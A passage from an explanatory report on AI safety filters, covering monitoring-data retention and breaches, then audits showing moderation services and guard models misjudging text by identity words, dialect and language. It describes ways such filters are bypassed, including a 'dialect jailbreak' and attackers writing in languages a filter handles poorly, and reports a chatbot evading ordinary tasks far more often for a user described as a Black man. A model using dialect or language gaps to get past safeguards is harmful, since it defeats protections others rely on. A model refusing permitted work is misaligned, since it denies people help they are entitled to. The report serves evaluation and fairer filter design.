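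Anthropic followed in September with a system that lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems analyse the data and send any flags to the customer's staff, with no need for review by Anthropic employees. The records still exist, but a break-in at Anthropic would expose fewer of them. The design suits cases where a thief uses a company's stolen credentials, but it could work less well if the people who receive the flags are misusing the model themselves.

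Willing's headline overstates the change. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed retention for at least 30 days as the default for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Eligible customers can use zero retention only until the new system is ready for them.

### The identity documents of Discord users

Appeals can create even more sensitive records. Users of the chat platform Discord sent photos of government IDs to appeal decisions about their age. In 2025, an attacker broke into 5CA, a customer service company that Discord used, and accessed some of those photos. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) reports that about 70,000 users may have had their ID photos exposed. The attacker may also have obtained names, email addresses, IP addresses, limited billing details and messages to support staff, but not passwords or full card numbers.

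SecurityWeek reported that the attackers claimed to have more than 2 million photographs. A Discord spokesperson told The Record that the circulating numbers were incorrect and part of an extortion attempt. Because the attackers had reason to exaggerate and Discord had reason to give the lowest figure it could defend, the 70,000 figure is best read as what the company has confirmed.

Discord stresses that the attacker breached its vendor and not Discord itself, but that matters little to users, who had no say in which company handled their documents. Someone whose age Discord had got wrong had to either accept the mistake or hand over an identity document to correct it.

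### Limiting what an attacker can reach

Short retention limits how much there is to steal. A service that receives 100 age appeals a day would hold 36,500 documents if it kept each one for a year, but only 700 if it deleted each one after a week. Users have to trust that the deletion happens, though. Fortune (2026) reports that Discord later promised to delete identity documents quickly, in most cases immediately after confirming the user's age, but that a since-deleted version of its FAQ appeared to contradict the company's claims. Short retention also makes it harder to detect slow campaigns of misuse, which was Anthropic's reason for keeping data.

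Storing sensitive data separately prevents one break-in from exposing everything. An operator can keep identity documents apart from support messages, and flagged text apart from the names of the people who wrote it. Provider keys are safer in a separate store than in the database the gateway uses to check callers, though a gateway that can fetch every key on request remains an attractive target.

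Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. X41 D-Sec advised LiteLLM users to run the gateway without root privileges, keep its management interface off untrusted networks and give the master key only to trusted administrators. Users needed this advice because no patch was available when the firm published the sandbox flaw on 8 April 2026, almost two months after finding it. Similarly, a reviewer who decides age appeals needs to see the document in the current case but not those from closed cases.

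Operators have to patch quickly because attackers read security advisories too. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026), citing the security company Sysdig, reports attempts to exploit the LiteLLM database flaw about 36 hours after its disclosure. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)* shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 8 May, with a patching deadline of 11 May. In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaffer, advise anyone who ran an affected version reachable from an untrusted network to check the database's query history, since a patch doesn't undo an earlier theft.

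Installing every release immediately is also risky, as the malicious version of Guardrails AI showed. Researchers caught that version within about two hours, so a company that waited one day before each update would have avoided it. The company would still have installed the LiteLLM fix before the first reported attacks, because the developers released the fix before they published the advisory.

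## Do safety classifiers flag some groups' speech more often?

Some safety classifiers flag harmless text about certain groups more often than similar text about others. The evidence is strongest for comments that mention gay people. The size of the gap depends on the filter, the group and how researchers measure it, and in some controlled tests the gap almost disappears.

### Text about a group and text by a group

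A filter can wrongly flag text about a group, such as a news report on a mosque, or text by members of a group, for example because of their dialect. A gay man who tells a chatbot "I am a gay man" is exposed to both kinds of error.

Most audits study text about groups, because a comment usually shows whom it mentions but not who wrote it. Dixon, Li and colleagues designed their method for this situation in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). For *Who Speaks Matters* (2024), researchers instead added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and counted how often four language models changed their hate speech verdicts. The rate varied by ethnicity.

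The two kinds of error often affect the same people, since members of a group are likely to write about it. But an audit of text about Muslims can't show how a filter treats Muslims' writing on other subjects, such as football.

### Three ways to measure unequal treatment

Demographic parity means that the filter flags the same share of texts for each group. Conditional statistical parity requires equal flag rates only among comparable texts, such as those with the same tone. Equal false positive rates mean that the filter flags the same share of each group's harmless texts. For groups A and B, with L for the property that makes texts comparable, the three conditions are

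P(flag | A) = P(flag | B)

P(flag | A, L) = P(flag | B, L)

P(flag | A, harmless) = P(flag | B, harmless)

Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts about each of two groups, A and B. People abuse A more often, so 300 posts about A are harmful, compared with 100 about B. The filter catches 80% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, whichever group they mention. It therefore flags 240 + 35 = 275 posts about A and 80 + 45 = 125 about B. All the flagged posts are hostile in tone, and the forum has 500 hostile posts about A and 250 about B.

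| Measure | Posts about A flagged | Posts about B flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (all posts) | 275 of 1,000 (27.5%) | 125 of 1,000 (12.5%) | 15 points |
| Conditional statistical parity (hostile posts) | 275 of 500 (55%) | 125 of 250 (50%) | 5 points |
| Equal false positive rates (harmless posts) | 35 of 700 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) | none |

The filter treats the two groups very differently by demographic parity, slightly differently by conditional statistical parity, and equally by false positive rate. Someone who wants to discuss group A without being blocked would care most about the false positive rate. The filter flags more posts about A because more of them are abusive, and removing that abuse protects the group.

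Equal flag rates, known as demographic parity, don't guarantee fair treatment. A filter could achieve them by flagging every post, flagging posts at random, or leaving most of the abuse of group A unflagged to match group B's flag rate. Dixon and colleagues use a stricter standard, equality of odds, which requires both false positive rates and false negative rates to be equal across groups.

### How identity words came to look toxic

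Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic but "Some people are straight" as harmless.

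The cause was the training data. People often used "gay" as an insult, so the word appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Bayes' rule turns these figures into the chance that a comment containing the word is toxic:

P(toxic | word) = P(word | toxic) · P(toxic) / P(word)

In a test sample from the same collection, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same share of the training data was toxic, about 58% of training comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with roughly 6% of those containing "heterosexual". The training data had too few harmless comments containing "gay", so the classifier treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity, much as some prompt injection filters treated "ignore" as a sign of an attack.

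An experiment by Dixon and colleagues supports this explanation. They added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen because they contained the affected identity words. The differences in false positive rates between words shrank by 29%, and the classifier stayed almost as accurate on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages didn't reduce the differences, so the improvement came from correcting the imbalance rather than from having more data.

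Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, checked whether this kind of correction had worked in Perspective API. They calculated how often a harmless sentence containing an identity word received a lower toxicity score than a toxic sentence about other identities, as it should. For "homosexual", Perspective's first toxicity model ranked 43% of such pairs correctly, worse than chance. A later version that used the correction ranked 91% correctly. For "gay", the figure rose from 57% to 84%.

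Those sentences came from simple templates. On real comments, the later model did better with short texts but changed much less overall, probably because Jigsaw had added most of the new training data to balance short comments. A company that tests its fix only on sentences like "I am a gay man" could therefore overestimate how much it has helped people who write longer comments.

### An audit of four commercial services

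In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) compared OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective API, Google Cloud's text moderation and a classifier from Clarifai. Operators use such services to moderate social media and to screen the data that customers submit for training language models. A biased filter could therefore remove harmless text about a group from a model's training data.

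The researchers used Jigsaw's public collection of online comments, in which human raters had recorded any gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation mentioned in each comment. For the main tests, they selected comments that mentioned only one identity. They compared comments about men with those about other genders, white people with other ethnicities, and heterosexual people with other orientations. For disability, they compared physical disabilities with other kinds, so this test can't show whether the services disadvantage disabled people as a whole. They also collected 1,147 comments from political forums on Reddit and labelled them left-leaning or right-leaning.

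Sexual orientation produced the largest gaps in all four services. OpenAI's service had the largest disparities overall and Google's the smallest. OpenAI's flag rates differed by 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. In comments that mentioned both gender and sexual orientation, the orientation gap rose to 17.1 points. In comments that mentioned both gender and ethnicity, the ethnicity gap doubled to 10.4 points while the gender gap halved. Tests of one characteristic at a time can therefore miss some of the inequality.

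These gaps are differences in flag rates, which include correct flags as well as false positives. Borkan and colleagues report that raters judged 28.4% of comments about gay people in the full Jigsaw collection toxic, compared with 22.8% of those about heterosexual people. A filter whose flags matched the raters' judgments exactly would therefore show a gap of about 5.6 points. OpenAI's gap is more than twice as large, which suggests that the service added some inequality, though the two calculations don't use exactly the same comments. Achara and Chhabra report the gaps as absolute values, so a gap alone doesn't show which group's comments the service flagged more often.

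To make the texts more comparable, they repeated the analysis on comments that another classifier had judged negative towards the group mentioned. On this measure, called conditional statistical parity, OpenAI's service again had the largest gaps. But a negative comment can be harmful or harmless, so this measure doesn't isolate false positives either.

Google's good result is hard to interpret because its service flagged far more comments than the others. The service scores text on 16 topics, some of which may have little to do with safety, and Achara and Chhabra counted a high score on any of them as "unsafe". If a filter flags most comments about every group, its flag rates can't differ much between groups. The results also depended on the score threshold, which was 0.5 for every service except OpenAI's, where they used the service's own overall flag. When they raised the threshold to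 0.7, Perspective's results became more equal and Google's less equal.

The audit used only English comments and tested OpenAI's text-moderation-007, not the omni-moderation-latest model that OpenAI now offers. It is therefore better evidence that commercial services had these problems than of which service is fairest today.

### When a paraphrase changes the verdict

Achara and Chhabra also tested whether rewording a comment without changing its meaning changed the services' verdicts. They reworded comments by translating them into German and back in one test, and by having GPT-3.5 paraphrase them in the other. The table shows how much the share of flagged comments changed, in percentage points.

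| Service | Back-translation, sexual orientation | Rewording, gender | Rewording, sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 20.1 | 31.8 |
| Google Cloud | 3.7 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Perspective | 2.6 | 7.3 | 14.4 |
| Clarifai | 2.9 | 6.0 | 8.9 |

More verdicts may have changed than these figures show, because a comment that becomes "safe" cancels out one that becomes "unsafe". Except at Google, rewording mostly turned "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones, including for comments that were still harmful.

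Some of the changed verdicts were correct, because GPT-3.5 often replaced an insult with a politer word. The researchers checked 300 harmful comments by hand and found that 35 had become harmless after rewording, too few to explain most of the changes in OpenAI's verdicts. Sensitivity to wording is also a fairness problem, because classifiers may flag people who write bluntly more often than people who make the same point politely. All four services were more sensitive to rewording in comments about sexual orientation than in those about gender, possibly just because they had flagged more of the comments about sexual orientation to begin with.

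### Why another audit ranked the services differently

A larger audit, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), nearly reversed the ranking. The researchers sent about five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. The audit covered OpenAI, Perspective and Google, and added services from Amazon and Microsoft. Half the texts in each collection were hateful or toxic and half were not, so the researchers could calculate false positive and false negative rates directly. The table gives results for long comments written by people (Civil Comments) and for partly machine-written texts in which most of the hate is implicit (ToxiGen).

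| Service | False positives, Civil Comments | False negatives, Civil Comments | False positives, ToxiGen | False negatives, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Google's service, which treated groups most equally in Achara and Chhabra's audit, flagged more than half the harmless comments in the Civil Comments dataset. It also treated some groups much worse than its averages suggest. Of ToxiGen's 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, Google flagged 385, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. The exact rate may differ for ordinary comments, since ToxiGen's texts are machine-written and *HateBench* (2025) reports that detectors can perform differently on machine-written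 and human-written text about the same group.

Hartmann and colleagues then changed only the identity word in a sentence, for example replacing a word for a minority with one for the majority group, and compared the scores. The rest of the sentence stayed the same, so the comparison wasn't affected by some groups attracting more abuse than others. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service and every set of sentences. "Gay" had the strongest effect, raising scores by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for "LGBTQ+".

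OpenAI's service was the least biased of the five in this test, though it had been the most unequal in Achara and Chhabra's. The two results are compatible because Achara and Chhabra compared different comments about different groups, and those comments probably differed in content as well as in the identity they mentioned. The word-swapping test is better evidence that an identity word itself affects the verdict, but it is less informative about the longer, messier comments that people write.

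The test also found little or no disadvantage for some groups. Words for Asian people made little difference to scores, and words for Latino people usually produced slightly lower scores than corresponding words for white people. The effects for women and Black people were small. The test had too few sentences about disability to give a reliable result. Hartmann and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which Perspective occasionally flagged too much text about particular groups but showed no systematic bias against any group.

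Two of the researchers examined a sample of 928 false positives by hand to find their causes. Neutral sentences that named a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives, 20% of Amazon's and 15% of OpenAI's, but only 6% of Perspective's. Jigsaw's long effort to correct this error may explain Perspective's low figure. Counter-speech, in which someone quotes or describes abuse in order to oppose it, accounted for 6–9% of each service's false positives. Another 10% of OpenAI's were reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility.

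### Do newer models do better?

The newest audit suggests that false positives have become less of a problem, at least in some language models. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in September 2026. They asked each model to label statements as hateful or not, using 421 sentence templates filled in for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Every model was more than 95% accurate on the full benchmark, averaged over hateful and harmless statements.

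GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 mistakes involved reclaimed slurs, which the benchmark includes only for some groups. When the sentences differed only in the group named, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points, or about three or four of the 96 harmless templates, and the margin of error only just excluded zero. For most other groups and models, the difference largely disappeared.

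The mistakes still harm the people who use those words. The model had more trouble with reclaimed slurs than with mentions of Black people in general, so adding neutral sentences about Black people to the training data would probably not fix the problem. Whether a reclaimed slur should be flagged may also depend on the community. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) argue in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that automated moderation fails to capture communities' different attitudes towards reclaimed language.

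Wang and Song did find that Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and that DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' written explanations tended to describe hostility towards women as personal dislike, or as aimed at one individual, but to describe the identical sentence about another group as hate. The gap was only 1.6 points for GLM, and MiniMax missed almost none of these statements. Hartmann and colleagues, however, found that commercial services were generally most accurate on content about women, so an operator can't assume that two filters have the same weakness.

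Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic reduced the gap only slightly, and the reduction could be due to chance. The same definition left out immigration status, and Hy4 then missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had caught before. Leaving a group out had a clearer effect than naming one, so an operator who writes a list of protected groups needs to test the filter on groups missing from the list as well as on those it names.

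These four are general language models from Chinese companies that follow a classification prompt. None of the three audits tested dedicated guard models such as Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard, so they provide no evidence on whether those models treat groups more equally. High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since Hy4 was 96% accurate but had the largest gap for women.

Any measure of false positives also depends on who judged the texts harmless. *NLPositionality* (2023) collected ratings of 300 texts from 484 volunteers. Raters from racial minorities judged one joking phrase about Asian people to be hate speech, while white raters were unsure. When Hartmann and colleagues reread their supposed false positives, they judged 10% of OpenAI's and 13% of Perspective's to be hateful after all. An auditor who relies on one set of raters may therefore count a correct flag as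 a mistake, or miss a mistake that another group would have noticed.

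## Why can dialect or language change a filter's verdict?

Dialect or language can change a filter's verdict because of the examples the filter learned from. People may have labelled harmless speech in a dialect as offensive, or the training data may contain too little of a dialect or language for the filter to learn what ordinary speech in it looks like. Either fault can produce a dialect penalty, where the verdict changes because of a text's dialect and not its meaning. A dialect can affect the verdict on any subject, including a request for a picture of a train, whereas an identity word affects only texts that mention a group.

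### How annotators' judgements reached the classifiers

African American English is a variety of English that many African Americans and some other people use. Perspective API once gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and an African American English equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", 95%. Speakers of the dialect understand both sentences as harmless.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for the cause of such scores in the training data. They examined two collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, that paid online workers had labelled and researchers often used to train hate speech classifiers. The more a tweet's vocabulary pointed to African American English, the more likely workers were to label it offensive in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive in the larger one (about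 0.35).

That correlation could partly reflect what the tweets said, because the smaller collection came from a search for terms in a hate speech database. An experiment on 1,351 of the tweets gave more direct evidence. Workers who were told nothing about dialect said that 42.5% of the African American English tweets could offend someone. When Sap and colleagues told other workers each tweet's probable dialect, the figure fell to 33.1%. Some of those workers may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced, but both groups judged the same text.

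Classifiers trained on the two collections reproduced the pattern. The first wrongly flagged as offensive 46.3% of the African American English tweets that workers had not called offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in English typical of white users. The second classifier's corresponding rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy would have thought the first classifier worked better on African American English (94.3%) than on white users' English (87.5%). Its accuracy was presumably higher on African American English because workers had labelled most of those tweets in that collection offensive.

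More careful labelling may not be enough to prevent this. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warned that a classifier could learn a false link between a dialect and abuse even from perfect labels.

### The same request in six varieties of English

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (August 2026) tested the filters around image generators with the same requests in several dialects, rather than comparing different people's tweets as Sap's team had. They began with 4,616 prompts in standard American English, of which 2,400 were harmless descriptions expanded from photo captions and 2,216 came from a public collection of harmful prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rewrote each one in African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English, producing 23,080 dialect prompts, each paired with its original.

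The comparison is valid only if rewriting the prompts in dialect preserved their meaning. The researchers had a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate the dialect prompts back into standard English. OpenAI's moderation service gave the original and the back-translation the same flag in 98.9% of pairs, and a model trained to compare meanings classified their content as the same in 98.5%. Because both texts in each pair were in standard English, a scorer's dialect bias couldn't distort the result. However, the check provides little evidence about whether the dialect was authentic, and no native speakers reviewed the prompts.

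Kim and colleagues tested three filters that examine the text of a prompt: NSFW-T, a small, freely available classifier; LatentGuard, which flags prompts that closely match any of a set of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service. In the table, FPR is the false positive rate and TPR is the true positive rate.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T FPR | NSFW-T TPR | LatentGuard FPR | LatentGuard TPR | OpenAI TPR |
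|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 8.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 2.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 8.6% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 1.3% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

Out of 1,000 harmless prompts, NSFW-T would flag about 156 in standard American English and 438 in Chicano English. It would flag about 80 in Jamaican English, so differing from standard American English doesn't always lead to more false flags.

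NSFW-T flagged African American English and Chicano English more than the other dialects, but its errors differed between the two. In African American English, its true and false positive rates both rose by 16 to 17 percentage points, much as if someone had lowered its threshold for that dialect. In Chicano English, its false positive rate rose by 28 points and its true positive rate by less than 5, so the filter became worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

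LatentGuard disadvantages dialect speakers through its false positives, which more than doubled for African American and Singaporean English. Kim and colleagues describe it as "over-flagging" harmful dialect prompts, but a filter is supposed to flag those.

OpenAI's service made the opposite error. It flagged at most 0.25% of harmless prompts in any variety, but it missed a larger share of harmful prompts in dialect than in standard English, by 3.1 percentage points for African American English and 4.6 for Jamaican English. Even in standard English, it caught only 30% of the harmful prompts. More than a third of all the harmful prompts concerned cartoon characters, logos or political subjects, which fit poorly into the service's categories, so the 30% figure is a poor measure of how well it detects violence or hate.

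Some guardrails steer the picture away from harmful content instead of blocking the prompt. One of these, PromptGuard, produced pictures that no longer matched the request well for about 20% of harmless requests in standard English and 40% to 50% of those in the dialects. Another, Safe Latent Diffusion, did this for fewer than 1% of requests in every variety, but it also left more than half of the harmful pictures harmful. It may have treated dialects equally only because it intervened so little. The measure of a mismatch is rough, since ordinary loss of quality can also make a picture match its request less well. Without a guardrail, dialect barely changed how harmful two image classifiers rated the pictures, so the generator itself doesn't seem to cause the problem.

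### Dialect or merely unfamiliar text?

A filter trained on standard English might react to anything unusual, including spelling mistakes. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to each standard English prompt. They increased the number of errors until the prompt was about as far from the original as its dialect version was, according to a model that represents texts as points in space. They then subtracted the change that the errors caused from the change that the dialect caused. The rate for standard English cancels out, which leaves

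dialect effect = flag rate on dialect prompts − flag rate on prompts with errors

Typing errors barely changed how often NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts. It flagged about 15.5% of the prompts with errors. Measured against that rate, the dialect effect was 28.3 percentage points for Chicano English and 16.8 for African American English.

The other filters reacted more to unfamiliar text in general. In the African American English comparison, typing errors raised LatentGuard's false positive rate by 3.1 points, which accounts for most of the 4.3-point rise that the dialect caused. In the Jamaican English comparison, typing errors lowered OpenAI's detection of harmful prompts by 2.8 points, and the dialect itself lowered it by another 1.8. Across the four dialects other than Indian English, typing errors left between 1.1 and 2.0 points of OpenAI's shortfall unexplained.

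The comparison rules out odd spelling as the cause of NSFW-T's false positives, but it doesn't rule out casual style. A harmless prompt describing a train at a station scored 0.15, while its Chicano English version, whose changes included "all glowing and stuff", scored 0.93. Kim and colleagues define Chicano English by the influence of Spanish on its sounds, words and grammar, but the part of the rewrite they print shows no such influence. Many people who speak standard English write that way to friends. A fourth version of each prompt, in casual standard English, would help show whether NSFW-T reacts to dialect or to informality. If it reacts to informality, the filter is still unfair, but to a larger and more mixed group of people.

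NSFW-T and LatentGuard, the two filters with more false positives in dialect, date from 2022 and 2024. The researchers couldn't test the private filters inside commercial image generators, so the 43.8% figure applies to one old, freely available classifier, not to the services most people use.

A smaller check suggests that OpenAI's problem also occurs outside English. The service caught 31.9% of harmful prompts in standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian. In Arabic, it caught 27.7% in the standard written language and 25.2% in the Egyptian dialect. False positives didn't change measurably. The check covered one filter and two pairs of varieties, again used machine-translated text, and didn't compare the effect of dialect with that of typing errors.

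### What retraining changed

Kim and colleagues next trained new classifiers with the same architecture as NSFW-T and varied how much dialect the training data contained. Each dialect prompt kept the label of its standard English original, so no annotator judged the dialect. A classifier trained only on standard English still flagged harmless dialect prompts more often, by 11.5 points on average. A lack of dialect examples in the training data was therefore enough to cause a dialect penalty, consistent with the 2020 warning about perfect labels.

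Ordinary training reduces the average error over all examples. With w for a group's share of the data and L for the error on that group, it minimises

total error = w₁·L₁ + w₂·L₂ + … + wₙ·Lₙ

If 99.5% of the examples are in standard English, the five dialects together carry a weight of 0.5%, so the classifier can do badly on all of them while barely raising its total error. Group-balanced sampling changes the weights without new data. It fills each training batch with roughly equal numbers of examples from every group, repeating the few dialect examples often. The groups here are the six varieties of English, each split into harmful and harmless prompts, and balancing them raises the dialects' combined weight to about 83%. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) uses the same balanced batches and also gives extra weight to whichever group has the largest error.

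The table gives averages over ten training runs. The gap is the average difference in false positive rate between a dialect and standard English.

| Standard English in the data | Training method | Accuracy on the worst group | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | ordinary | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% | ordinary | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
| 99.5% | group-balanced sampling | 90.8% | 3.0 points |
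| 99.5% | GroupDRO | 91.5% | 2.9 points |
| 99.0% | ordinary | 99.5% | 0.1 points |
| 17% (equal shares) | ordinary | over 99.9% | 0.0 points |

Group-balanced sampling accounted for nearly all of the improvement that GroupDRO achieved at 99.5%. But the standard deviations of the gap across runs were 5.6 to 6.8 points, so even the fall from 5.2 to 3.0 could be chance. Adding dialect examples had a much clearer effect, and the gap almost vanished under ordinary training once they made up 1% of the data.

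Kim and colleagues' results suggest that an operator may not need a fully balanced collection of dialect data, which they call "practically infeasible". One percent of the training set of roughly 4,150 prompts is about 40 prompts, or eight per dialect, and a community organisation could write that many in an afternoon.

Real filters would probably need more than this experiment suggests. The harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a different collection, so a classifier could score almost 100% by recognising a prompt's source without learning much about harm. The test prompts came from the same two sources and the same machine translator. The experiment also covered only one text classifier and did not include guardrails such as PromptGuard.

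### Stating an identity and sounding like it

Chatbots can also learn to treat people differently from their own safety training, without a separate filter. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some conditions, they told the model that the user was a Black, Singaporean or white man. In others, they left this out and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English. Only Google's Gemma-3-12B ever failed to comply. Almost all of its 1,743 failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and 38 were explicit refusals on policy grounds.

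| What the model received | Evasions in about 2,200 prompts |
|---|---|
| Standard English, user described as a Black man | 630 (29%) |
| African American English, no stated identity | 116 (5%) |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 (4%) |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 (1%) |

Haq and Saldías call the low figures for dialect a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets around the model's safeguards. The table doesn't support this for African American English, because Gemma evaded slightly more often than with plain standard English. Most of the drop from 630 to 116 probably came from leaving out the stated identity. Singlish did reduce evasions below the standard English level, but the study used one fixed instruction per dialect, so the wording of that instruction may be the cause. The clearest finding is that describing the user as a Black man made Gemma much less helpful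 with identical tasks. A chatbot that stores facts about its users could repeat this effect in every later conversation.

Telling a model which dialect it is reading may not help either. Sap's annotators became more lenient when they knew the dialect, but *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that naming the dialect made every language model tested more biased against African American English when judging people's traits from their tweets. Judging traits isn't the same as judging safety, but an operator who adds a note about dialect to a guard model's policy should test whether it makes the verdicts worse.

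### Guard models in other languages

The best recent comparison of guard models across languages is in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026). It used short texts in eleven languages, written or checked by native speakers. The harmless texts resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted abuse to oppose it. The hateful texts contained no slurs, swearing or open insults. The table gives results for six of the languages. The Hindi texts were in Latin script, as much informal Hindi online is.

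| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B, harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B, hate missed | PolyGuard, harmless flagged | PolyGuard, hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

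Qwen3Guard's false positive rate varied across languages no more than chance would produce, but it missed more than seven times as much hate in Arabic as in English. PolyGuard made both kinds of error more often in Arabic than in English, even though Arabic is one of its 17 training languages. Native speakers judged the Arabic texts more accurately than either filter, with an error rate of 14% averaged over the two kinds of error, compared with 42% for PolyGuard and 46% for Qwen3Guard.

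A larger model didn't close the gap between English and Arabic. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, missed 15.0% of the hate in English and 49.7% in Arabic. The 8-billion-parameter version missed less in English but more in Arabic.

Both guard models flagged the fewest harmless texts in Hindi, but they also missed the most hate in that language. An audit that measured only false positives would therefore have ranked Hindi speakers as the best treated.

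These rates don't predict errors on everyday text, because the harmless examples were deliberately difficult and both guard models were built to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech. The hateful texts in each language also came from only about 20 templates. Sabadin and colleagues argue for judging behaviour instead of vocabulary, and all of them work for or advise Tuteliq, which sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour. Their test shows weaknesses in existing filters, but they haven't tested whether a filter built on their principle would do better.

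Some measured gaps between languages are sampling noise. If a filter had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and an auditor tested 100 texts in each, the highest and lowest measured error rates would differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 400 texts each, the average gap would still be 4.6 points. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text filter, reports false positive rates of 4.3% on texts written in Ukrainian and 1.3% on English ones, with overlapping margins of error. The rate was only 0.8% on Ukrainian translations of the English texts, so the researchers suspect that the original Ukrainian texts were harder to classify, not that the filter handles Ukrainian badly.

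Other filters tend to flag too much. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a filter built for Polish, reports that competing multilingual guard models wrongly flagged 16–17% of Polish prompts. Its developers labelled only texts that at least one filter had flagged, so they couldn't measure how much harm each filter missed. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the smaller version of its own guard model missed 9.5% of harm in English and a smaller share in every other group of languages, but flagged far too many harmless texts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages.

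HaloGuard's developers link this over-flagging to limited training data. Harmful examples made up about 29% of the data in Indic languages and 30% in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 45% in English. This was partly because the model that translated the English examples refused more of the harmful ones for these languages. Kim and colleagues also lost prompts in the most graphic categories because their translator refused them. A safety-trained model can therefore leave gaps in the data used to build the next filter.

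### How an unfair filter becomes an insecure one

Sabadin and colleagues argue that filters produce both false positives and missed harm because they classify text by its surface features instead of by what it does. A filter that has learned to treat a dialect's ordinary words as warning signs silences the people who use them. The same filter can miss abuse against those people if the abuse uses words that weren't marked as harmful in the training data. Annotators can introduce both errors. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary of *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* also found that Perspective API's scores matched the ratings of some groups of annotators better than others.

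Who loses protection depends on what the filter guards. On a social network, abuse in Arabic mostly reaches people who read Arabic, so a filter that handles Arabic badly leaves those readers less protected. Sabadin and colleagues cite Amnesty International's 2023 report that Meta's moderation systems failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the conflict in northern Ethiopia. When an image generator's filter misses a prompt, the person who wrote it gets a harmful picture, and the harm falls on whoever appears in the picture or sees it.

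Missed harm in one language is also a security problem for everyone, because an attacker can choose which language to write in. With s for each language's share of traffic and m for the filter's miss rate in it, an operator's overall miss rate is

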